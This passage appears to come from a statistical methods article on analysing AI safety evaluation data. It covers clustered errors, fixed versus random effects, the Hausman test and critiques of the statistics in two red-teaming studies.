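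In the ten-model example, developer 1's two models would be expected to fail 6.4 times at the overall failure rate of 3.2%. They failed 13 times, a deviation of 6.6. The deviations for the other three developers are −6.6, 9.6 and −9.6. Squaring and adding the four deviations, taking the square root and dividing by 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.65 percentage points. Models with no failures cause no difficulty here, because their deviations from the average are not zero. But if none of the ten models had failed, the standard error would be zero.

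Miller had many more clusters in mind. His clusters were groups of related questions, such as the 588 reading passages in DROP or the 250 problems in MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages. On MGSM, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. He recommends printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which is especially useful when there are few clusters. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements clustered errors and related methods for tables of evaluation results. Its documentation paper describes every routine as decades old.

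With four clusters, the formula is unreliable. It estimates a variance from only four squared deviations, and those are too small on average because the analyst measures them from a mean calculated from the same data. The resulting intervals also rely on the central limit theorem, which Bowyer and colleagues warn against using when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. For clustered data, the number of clusters matters more than the number of rows.

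The simplest correction multiplies the variance by G / (G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For four developers, the standard error rises to 1.90 points and the multiplier to 3.18. The 95% interval for the failure rate widens from 3.2% ± 3.2 points to 3.2% ± 6.1 points. Failure rates below zero are impossible, but the interval's width fairly reflects how little can be learned about developers in general from only four.

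Some more elaborate corrections enlarge each cluster's deviation according to its influence on the fit. Others recalculate the estimate without each cluster in turn. Leaving out one developer at a time gives failure rates between 2.0% and 4.6%, and again a standard error of about 1.9 points. The wild cluster bootstrap simulates new data sets by randomly reversing the signs of whole clusters' residuals. Four clusters allow 2^4 = 16 sign patterns, so in its usual form a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/16 = 0.125, however large the effect. Ten clusters allow 1,024 patterns, which is enough for a test but doesn't make the ten models representative.

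Generalised estimating equations (GEE), which Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced in 1986, extend clustered errors to logistic regression. The analyst chooses a working correlation between results in the same group, which GEE uses to weight the data. If the working correlation is wrong, the estimate is less precise but still converges to the right value as the number of clusters grows, and clustered standard errors account for the mistake. GEE has no group intercepts, so clean groups neither drop out nor cause separation. Its odds ratio compares average failure rates and is 3.10 in the ten-model example, the same as the pooled odds ratio. GEE has the same trouble with few clusters as other uses of clustered errors, and it uses similar corrections.

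### How two red-teaming studies treated models and prompts

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* compares four named language models, so it gives each a free coefficient. This is sensible because readers want to know about those specific models, and four are too few to estimate a variance. The 726 prompts and the participants get random intercepts, with a variance of 0.43 for the participant intercepts. It is unclear who the participants are, because the appendix uses "participants" for both the 26 people who wrote prompts and the 17 who rated responses, while the main text mentions annotators.

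The large variance between prompts makes non-collapsibility a serious problem for readers. On prompts with images, the coefficient for Pixtral 12B relative to GPT-4o is 4.67, an odds ratio of about 107. (The text gives 4.27, which is probably a misprint because it lies outside the interval in the full table.) The raw failure rates on those prompts were 61% for Pixtral 12B and 8% for GPT-4o, which give an odds ratio of 18. Both odds ratios are legitimate, but the larger one compares the models on the same prompt with the same participant, while the smaller one compares their average failure rates.

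Failure rates differ in the same way. The fitted model gives GPT-4o a failure rate of 6.7% across prompts with and without images, whereas the raw rate was 19%. The lower figure describes a typical prompt. Averaging the fitted rate over the estimated distributions of prompts and participants, separately for each kind of prompt, gives about 18%.

The study's standard errors are probably too small. Its log-likelihood is −16,515, but guessing at random would give about −2,013 for 2,904 pass-fail responses. The researchers must therefore have fitted the regression to the 47,408 individual ratings, about 16 per response. The regression has no intercept for each response, so 16 people who agree that one response is harmful count as 16 separate failures, apart from what the prompt and participant intercepts explain. If raters always agreed, the standard errors for differences between AI models could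 be up to four times too small. The largest differences would still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but the coefficient of −0.28 for Claude relative to GPT-4o (standard error 0.08) might not be.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, made the opposite choice about language models. Because they wanted to know how the instructions given to red-teamers affect failure rates, they gave random intercepts to the target models and free coefficients to properties of the instructions. They also gave random intercepts to the instruction templates and the risk domains.

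| Random intercept | Levels | Variance | Standard deviation | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 5 | 0.074 | 0.273 | 1.31 |
| Risk domain | 3 | 0.046 | 0.214 | 1.24 |
| Template | 5 | 0.021 | 0.144 | 1.16 |

The last column shows the effect of moving one standard deviation. Feffer and colleagues conclude from these figures that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. That conclusion is too confident for three domains and five models. Even if the true intercepts were known exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.11 to 1.3 for domains and from 0.16 to 0.8 for target models. The five targets are also less varied than they appear, since three are Mistral models and the other two are GLM models. The analysis has no developer intercept, and two developers would have been too few to support one.

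The 20,812 responses in this study came from 45 sets of instructions, and the regression has no intercept for each set. Instruction length is a property of the set, so its effect is estimated by comparing 45 sets with about 460 responses each. If responses to the same set had a correlation of just 0.01 after accounting for everything else, the design effect would be about 5.6. As a rough correction, we can divide the test statistics by this number. The statistic for length would fall from 151 to 27, which is still strong evidence, but the statistic for whether the instructions define harm would fall from 4.1 to 0.7 and no longer be significant. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledge that harm definitions and examples are constant within each of the five templates, so other features of the templates may explain their apparent effects.

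### Scenarios, instances and samples

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a simple formula for deciding where to spend an evaluation budget. In their terms, a scenario contains M instances (tasks), and the agent attempts each instance N times. Each attempt is a sample. Let B be the variance of the true success rates between instances, and W the average of ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is an instance's true success rate. The variance of the average success rate is then

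(B + W/N) / M

The W/N term is the chance error in each instance's observed rate. Taking more samples per instance reduces this term but not B, which comes from having tested only M of the possible instances. Averaging over M instances divides both terms by M.

Their simulated example has 20 instances with 20 samples each and success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The estimated standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 samples as independent gave 0.025. For this distribution, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.068. Increasing the samples to 100 per instance would lower the standard error only to 0.065, while doubling the number of instances would lower it to 0.048.

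The same formula applies one level up, with scenarios as the units. Milletarì and Kundu compare a language model before and after fine-tuning on about 500 instances in five business scenarios. Success rates rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points across scenarios, with an average gain of 9.0 points. Combining the published standard errors for the five gains gives that average a standard error of 0.5 points. But if the five scenarios are a sample of all business scenarios, the spread in their gains gives a standard error of about 1.7 points.

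Whether the higher-level variation counts as error therefore depends on the claim. In the ten-model example, the standard error of the 3.2% failure rate is about 0.5 percentage points if the claim is about these ten models, 1.7 if it is about models in general, and 1.9 if it is about developers in general. The formula has the usual weakness with clean groups. Milletarì and Kundu point out that an instance with no successes gets an estimated standard error of zero.

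### Reliability of agent leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues ask a related question about rankings. They define reliability as the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For language models tested on T tasks with S scaffolds, it is

σ²_M / [σ²_M + σ²_MT / T + σ²_MS / S + (π²/3) / (TS)]

Here σ²_M is the variance between models. The next two terms measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task and on the scaffold, and the last is the residual variance of the logistic model. As T grows, the second and fourth terms approach zero but σ²_MS / S remains, so adding tasks can't make up for having few scaffolds.

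Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10 on each benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. When Hardy and colleagues ranked combinations of model and scaffold instead of models alone, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, because differences between scaffolds then counted as part of what the leaderboard measures. For ranking models across varied tasks, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

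These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also caution that reliability falls when the models are close in ability, even if the benchmark is good. Still, the argument applies to safety evaluations in which every model sits behind its developer's own filter. Adding prompts would make the estimate for each combination of model and filter more precise, but it wouldn't show which model is safer without its filter.

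The formula overstates reliability when failures are rare. Its residual variance of π²/3, about 3.3 per response, applies to the unobservable scale mentioned earlier, and pass-fail results contain less information than measurements on that scale would. The variance of an estimated log-odds is roughly 1 / [np(1 − p)], which is 4/n at a failure rate of 50% but 101/n at 1%. With 100 prompts per model, a standard deviation of 0.78 between models and no other sources of variation, the formula gives a reliability of 0.95, but the true reliability at a failure rate of 1% would be about 0.38.

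## Which model suits which evaluation question

A random-intercept model assumes that a group's intercept is unrelated to the predictors. When evaluators compare framed with plain prompts, the share of framed prompts each AI model receives must therefore be unrelated to how safe it is. Otherwise, the estimated framing effect includes part of the difference between AI models. A fixed-effects model does not make this assumption. The choice between them depends on how evaluators distributed the prompts and on whether the question concerns prompts or whole AI models. Cook and colleagues found the first of these dependencies in simulations that varied the correlation between intercepts and predictors.

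### When the less safe model gets more framed prompts

Suppose framing has no effect on two AI models, K and L, which are not in the ten-model example. K fails on 20% of prompts and L on 5%. The evaluators suspect that K is unsafe and send it most of the framed prompts.

| Model | Framed prompts | Failures | Plain prompts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| L | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
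| Total | 100 | 17 | 100 | 8 |

The odds ratio for framing is exactly 1 within each model. In the totals across models, it is (17 × 92) / (83 × 8) = 2.36, and framing appears to raise the failure rate by 9 percentage points.

For the same 200 results, a fixed-effects model gives the correct odds ratio of 1, while a random-intercept model gives about 1.3. Adding more pairs of AI models with the same results would make the 1.3 estimate more precise but no closer to 1.

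The random-intercept estimate falls between the results of two comparisons. The first, between framed and plain prompts within each model, shows no effect. The second is between K and L. K's log-odds of failure are 1.56 higher and its share of framed prompts is 0.6 higher, so if framing explained the whole gap, β would be 1.56 / 0.6 = 2.6, an odds ratio of 13. Fixed effects use only the comparison within models. A pooled regression uses both and treats them as equally reliable. Random intercepts also use both, but give less weight to the comparison between models because failure rates also differ between models for other reasons.

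Clark and Linzer (2015), in *Should I Use Fixed or Random Effects?*, give the weighting for a linear model. The random-intercept estimate is the same as subtracting a fraction λ of each group's mean from the data and then running an ordinary regression, where

λ = 1 − √[s² / (s² + nσ²)]

Here s² is the variance of results within a group, n is the number of results per group, and σ² is the variance of the intercepts. The estimate equals the pooled estimate at λ = 0 and the fixed-effects estimate at λ = 1. As n grows, λ approaches 1.

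For logistic regression, replacing s² with 1 / [p(1 − p)] gives a rough equivalent. With 100 prompts per model and σ = 1.5, λ is about 0.78 at a failure rate of 10%, 0.44 at 1% and 0.10 at 0.1%. The number of failures per model matters more than the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts each for K and L, in the same proportions, the random-intercept odds ratio falls from 1.3 to about 1.02. But if their failure rates were 2% and 0.5% instead of 20% and 5%, it would take 1,000 prompts each to bring the odds ratio down to about 1.3.

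A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one if it varies less from sample to sample. Clark and Linzer simulated linear models with 10 to 100 groups, 5 to 50 observations per group, and correlations of 0 to 0.95 between the predictor and the intercepts. When the predictor varied a lot within groups, fixed and random effects were about equally accurate in nearly all cases. When it varied little within groups, random effects were often more accurate in data sets of fewer than about 200 observations. In larger data sets, fixed effects became preferable once the correlation exceeded 0.2 to 0.3.

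Their threshold of 200 does not carry over directly to pass-fail data. By the rough conversion above, 200 of their observations contain about as much information as 20,000 pass-fail responses at a failure rate of 1%, so a safety evaluation with thousands of responses may still count as a small data set.

### Balanced designs, adaptive red-teaming and volunteers

Evaluators can remove this source of bias by using the same mix of conditions for every model, as in the ten-model example. The share of framed prompts then can't be correlated with the intercepts, even if some models get more prompts than others. Assigning conditions at random has the same effect on average.

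Adaptive red-teaming creates the correlation because testers focus where they have already found failures. If they send more framed prompts to models that failed early, the comparison of K and L shows the result.

Adaptive testing can also make a fixed-effects model misleading. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 plain requests to one AI model and reframes a request only if the AI model refuses it. Each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a failure, whether plain or reframed. On average, 100 plain requests produce failures. The tester reframes the other 900, and 90 of those produce failures.

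With an intercept for each request, only those 90 requests are informative, and in all of them the model passed the plain version and failed the framed one. The conditional logit therefore estimates an infinite odds ratio, although framing has no effect. The opposite result, a plain failure followed by a framed pass, could never appear because the tester stopped after a plain failure. If the tester had sent both versions of every request, about 90 requests would have shown each result and the estimated odds ratio would have been close to 1. The condition of the next prompt must therefore not depend on the last verdict unless the analysis models the tester's rule.

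Voluntary testing can reverse the bias. Developers who are confident in their models may agree to adversarial testing, while others allow only plain prompts. If L had received the 80 framed prompts and K only 20, the pooled odds ratio would have been 0.42, and framing would have seemed to make models safer.

Evaluators who know why the testing was unequal can at least predict the direction of the bias. Its sign is the sign of the correlation between the predictor and the unmeasured factor, multiplied by the sign of that factor's effect on the outcome. King (2001) explains this rule for linear models in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety* and considers it a usually reliable guide for logistic ones. Here the unmeasured factor is an AI model's general lack of safety, which always increases failures, so sending more framed prompts to less safe models makes framing look more harmful than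 it is.

### The within-between model

Yair Mundlak proposed in 1978 that analysts keep the random intercepts but add each group's average of the predictor to the regression. For framing, this is the share of a model's prompts that were framed, x̄_g:

logit(p_gi) = μ + βx_gi + δx̄_g + u_g

The coefficient β now measures the effect of framing within a model. The coefficient δ measures how much more often models with a larger share of framed prompts fail, beyond the within-model effect. For K and L, β is 0, so the odds ratio for framing is 1 again, and δ is 2.6. With only two models, δ fits the gap between them exactly, so a real analysis would need many more. Chamberlain later generalised the method by giving the predictor's value on each occasion its own coefficient.

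An equivalent version, the within-between model, uses x_gi − x̄_g and x̄_g as the two predictors, so one coefficient is the effect within groups and the other is the effect between groups. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) describes it as the most general of the three models, with all the strengths of the other two. It outperformed both in finite samples in the simulations reported in *Random-Effects, Fixed-Effects and the within-between Specification for Clustered Data* (Dieleman and Templin, 2014).

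The claim is easy to defend for linear regression, because the estimate of β is identical to the fixed-effects estimate. In logistic regression the two estimates agree exactly only in special cases, such as when each model's observed failure rate is the same on framed and plain prompts. In that case, β = 0 solves the score equation for β whenever the score equation for δ holds, so the estimated odds ratio is 1 however the intercepts are distributed.

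If framing has an effect, the estimate depends on how the intercepts relate to the shares of framed prompts. The regression assumes that this relationship is linear, with normally distributed deviations of constant variance. Testers might send extra framed prompts only to the few worst models, which would produce a sharp bend in the line. Models that cannot fail would not fit the line either. The conditional logit makes none of these assumptions, so it is the safer choice if the evaluator wants only the odds ratio for framing.

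The within-between model is useful when the evaluator also wants failure rates for individual models or the effect of a model-level trait, because it keeps the groups without failures. In a balanced evaluation, the extra term x̄_g is redundant because it has the same value for every model, so software can't separate its effect from the constant.

It also does not help with the tester who reframes only refused requests. The share of framed prompts then depends on the verdicts, so adding it to the regression can introduce bias.

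### The Hausman test

Many researchers choose between fixed and random effects with a test that Jerry Hausman published in 1978. If the intercepts are unrelated to the predictor, both estimates should be close to the true β, and the random-intercept estimate should be more precise. A large difference between them is evidence of a correlation. For a single coefficient, the statistic is

H = (β_fixed − β_random)² / [Var(β_fixed) − Var(β_random)]

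and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

For K and L, the fixed-effects estimate is 0 with a standard error of 0.55, and the random-intercept estimate is 0.26 with a standard error of about 0.52. This makes H about 2.1, with a p-value of about 0.15. The test does not reject random intercepts, although the less safe model received four times as many framed prompts as the safer one.

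More models would make the test more powerful, but rare failures weaken it. When few responses fail, the fixed-effects estimate is imprecise, so even a large gap between the two estimates could be due to chance. The random-intercept estimate is also most biased in this case, because it relies more on the comparison between models. If K and L failed on 2% and 0.5% of their 100 prompts, the fixed-effects standard error would be about 1.6, and even the full pooled bias, an odds ratio of 2.1, would be only half a standard error.

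Clark and Linzer argue that the true correlation is almost never exactly zero, so a nonsignificant result most likely means the test lacked power. They add that the test does not show whether the bias from random effects is worth the reduction in variance, which is the question that matters. In Dieleman and Templin's simulations, the test selected the estimator with the smallest absolute error only 61% of the time.

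A significant result is also hard to interpret. According to *Not so harmless after all*, the test shows whether the two sets of estimates differ, and a difference is evidence against random effects only if omitted group-level variables are its sole possible cause. Pass-fail data can have other causes of a difference. For example, if each prompt has its own dummy variable, the incidental parameter problem alone could lead the test to reject random intercepts, so the fixed-effects estimates should come from a conditional logit.

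Stata describes an alternative test, based on Mundlak's equation, of whether δ is zero. The result is usually easier to interpret because the confidence interval for δ shows how large a correlation is compatible with the data. An evaluator who knows that testers chose prompts adaptively should not need either test to decide that plain random intercepts are unsuitable.

### The "Dirty Pool" exchange

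The best-known argument about fixed effects and groups without events took place in *International Organization* in 2001. In *Dirty Pool*, the political scientists Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon criticised studies of war that pooled data on many pairs of countries. Such pairs differ in ways researchers have not measured, such as historical animosity. If these differences are correlated with democracy, the pooled estimate of democracy's effect on conflict is biased.

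Their remedy was an intercept for each pair of countries. King summarises the results as relative risks, meaning the probability of a military dispute between fairly undemocratic countries divided by the probability of one between fairly democratic countries. The pooled data for 1951 to 1992 gave a relative risk of 1.8. With fixed effects it was 1.0, so democracy seemed to have no effect.

In Green, Kim and Yoon's study, mentioned earlier, 93% of the data did not enter the likelihood because 2,877 pairs of countries never had a dispute. Of the 198 pairs that did, 116 had only one. Green, Kim and Yoon accepted the loss of data. They argued that finding more peaceful democratic pairs would not be informative, because nobody knows how likely those pairs were to fight in the first place.

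Beck and Katz (2001), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water*, called the conclusion about democracy "simply nonsense" and compared it to a study of a gene and cancer. Suppose 10% of people without the gene develop cancer within five years, against 50% of people with it, an odds ratio of 9. An analyst who records each person's health every year and gives each person an intercept drops everyone who stayed healthy from the sample. Everyone left developed cancer, so the gene appears to make no difference.

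John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who also replied, could not believe that 97,150 yearly observations of peaceful pairs contained no information about the causes of war. They extended the data back to 1885 and found a relative risk of 1.7 in the pooled analysis and 1.4 with fixed effects, so part of the effect returned when more pairs had a dispute on record.

King, whom the journal asked to adjudicate, agreed with each side in part. He thought that Green, Kim and Yoon had identified a serious problem that earlier research had ignored, but that their solution did not work for rare events. With so few disputes per pair, the remaining data contained too little information. Fixed-effects estimates for shorter periods varied wildly, with relative risks of 0.9 for 1951–65, 0.8 for 1965–85 and 6.0 for 1985–92. King also objected that a relative risk was the only useful quantity the method could provide,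 and that a relative risk of 2 could mean a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion. (Davezies and colleagues later showed how to calculate bounds on the average effect.)

Beck and Katz recommended models with random variation between pairs of countries, or split-population models, in which some pairs can never fight. Both keep peaceful pairs in the data. King warned that the standard versions "would fix nothing" because they assume that unmeasured differences between pairs are independent of democracy, when their correlation with democracy was the original problem. He advised researchers to relax that assumption and, above all, to measure the missing variables. One way to relax it is the within-between model, which *Estimating between- and within-cluster covariate effects* (2001) applied to international disputes, using a logistic regression with separate effects within and between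 pairs.

The exchange is easier to settle for AI evaluations than it was for wars, because the gene example and the framing example involve different questions. A gene never changes within a person, so a fixed-effects model cannot estimate its effect, and the healthy people are essential evidence. A prompt condition varies within every AI model, and evaluators can assign it, so leaving out the AI models without failures does not harm the estimate of the odds ratio, though it still distorts the risk difference. Beck and Katz's statement that fixed effects are "never a good idea" for data like these is therefore too strong as advice to evaluators. By 2018, Beck was comparing ways to fit fixed-effects logistic models instead of rejecting them.

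Democracy is an intermediate case because it changes over time in some pairs of countries and stays constant in most. A safety filter that a few developers added between two rounds of testing would be similar. A fixed-effects analysis would use only the models whose filter changed and that failed at least once. An evaluator should report both that estimate and a comparison of models that always had the filter with models that never did, since the two may differ for good reasons.

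### Traits of whole models

Some questions concern traits that are constant within a model, such as whether its weights are public. Suppose that in the ten-model example A, B, D, G and H have open weights and the other five do not. The open models failed 29 times in 500 (5.8%) and the closed ones 3 times in 500 (0.6%), an odds ratio of 10.2. Deleting the six models with no failures would leave three open models and one closed one, and the odds ratio would fall to 3.5. It would fall because four of the six deleted models are closed, so deleting them raises the closed failure rate proportionally more than the open one.

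A fixed-effects model can't estimate the effect of openness on failure, so the analyst needs random intercepts or a simple comparison of the models' failure rates. Either way, the sample size for openness is ten models. Treating the 1,000 responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.000003. But there are 252 ways to label five of the ten models as open, and 21 of them put at least 29 of the 32 failures in the open group. Another 21 give a difference at least as large in the other direction, so the p-value is 42/252, or about 0.17.

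The correlation assumption also applies to traits, and evaluators can't satisfy it through study design because they don't randomly assign open weights to models. Open models might be smaller or older, or run without their developers' filters. Adding a group mean doesn't help, because a trait is constant within each model and its mean is therefore the trait itself. King's advice to collect better data is the most useful here. Evaluators who record each model's size, release date and filters can adjust for them, although with ten models they could make only one or two adjustments. Adding a free intercept for each developer would remove some of the other differences.

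### Single models, rankings and predictions

For a single model that never failed, the main result should be the exact upper bound on its failure rate, because this bound does not depend on other models' results. A random-intercept estimate can appear next to the bound but should not replace it, because an evaluator can lower that estimate just by testing the model alongside safer ones.

Random-intercept estimates rank models with no failures by how many prompts they received, so a model that passed all 1,000 of its prompts ranks above one that passed all 10. The first model has more evidence in its favour, but it may not be safer. Models with no failures should therefore share a rank unless their intervals differ clearly.

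Similar caution applies to developers, especially since there are only four. Developer 4 had no failures and developer 2 had three, the same gap as between models E and C, and it is no stronger evidence of a real difference. Allowing for differences among each developer's models would weaken that evidence further.

Predicting a new AI model's failure rate requires random intercepts because, as Clark and Linzer point out, a fixed-effects regression has no intercept for a group outside the data. The prediction assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the tested ones. If developers volunteered their models for testing, the prediction applies to other volunteered models and may be too optimistic for a model whose developer declined.

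| Question | Suitable analysis | What to report about groups with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| How does a prompt condition affect failures? | Conditional logit for the odds ratio, or random intercepts if every model received the same mix of conditions. Raw rates for the risk difference if the mix was the same. | How many groups the odds ratio leaves out, and how many prompts each received. Include them in the risk difference. |
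| How does a model-level trait, such as open weights, affect failures? | Random intercepts for AI models, with adjustment for other measured traits. | How many there are with and without the trait. Keep all of them in the analysis. |
| How often does one spotless model fail? | Exact upper bound, with a random-intercept estimate as a supplement. | The number of prompts, the bound, the estimate under at least two priors, and any check for filters or scoring errors. |
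| Which developers are safer? | The same prompts for every model, then a three-level model with at least two values for the spread between developers. | A shared rank for clean developers, with a bound on each one's average failure rate. |
| How often will a new model fail? | Random intercepts, averaged over the fitted distribution. | The observed and predicted shares of clean models, and how the prediction changes if some models cannot fail. |
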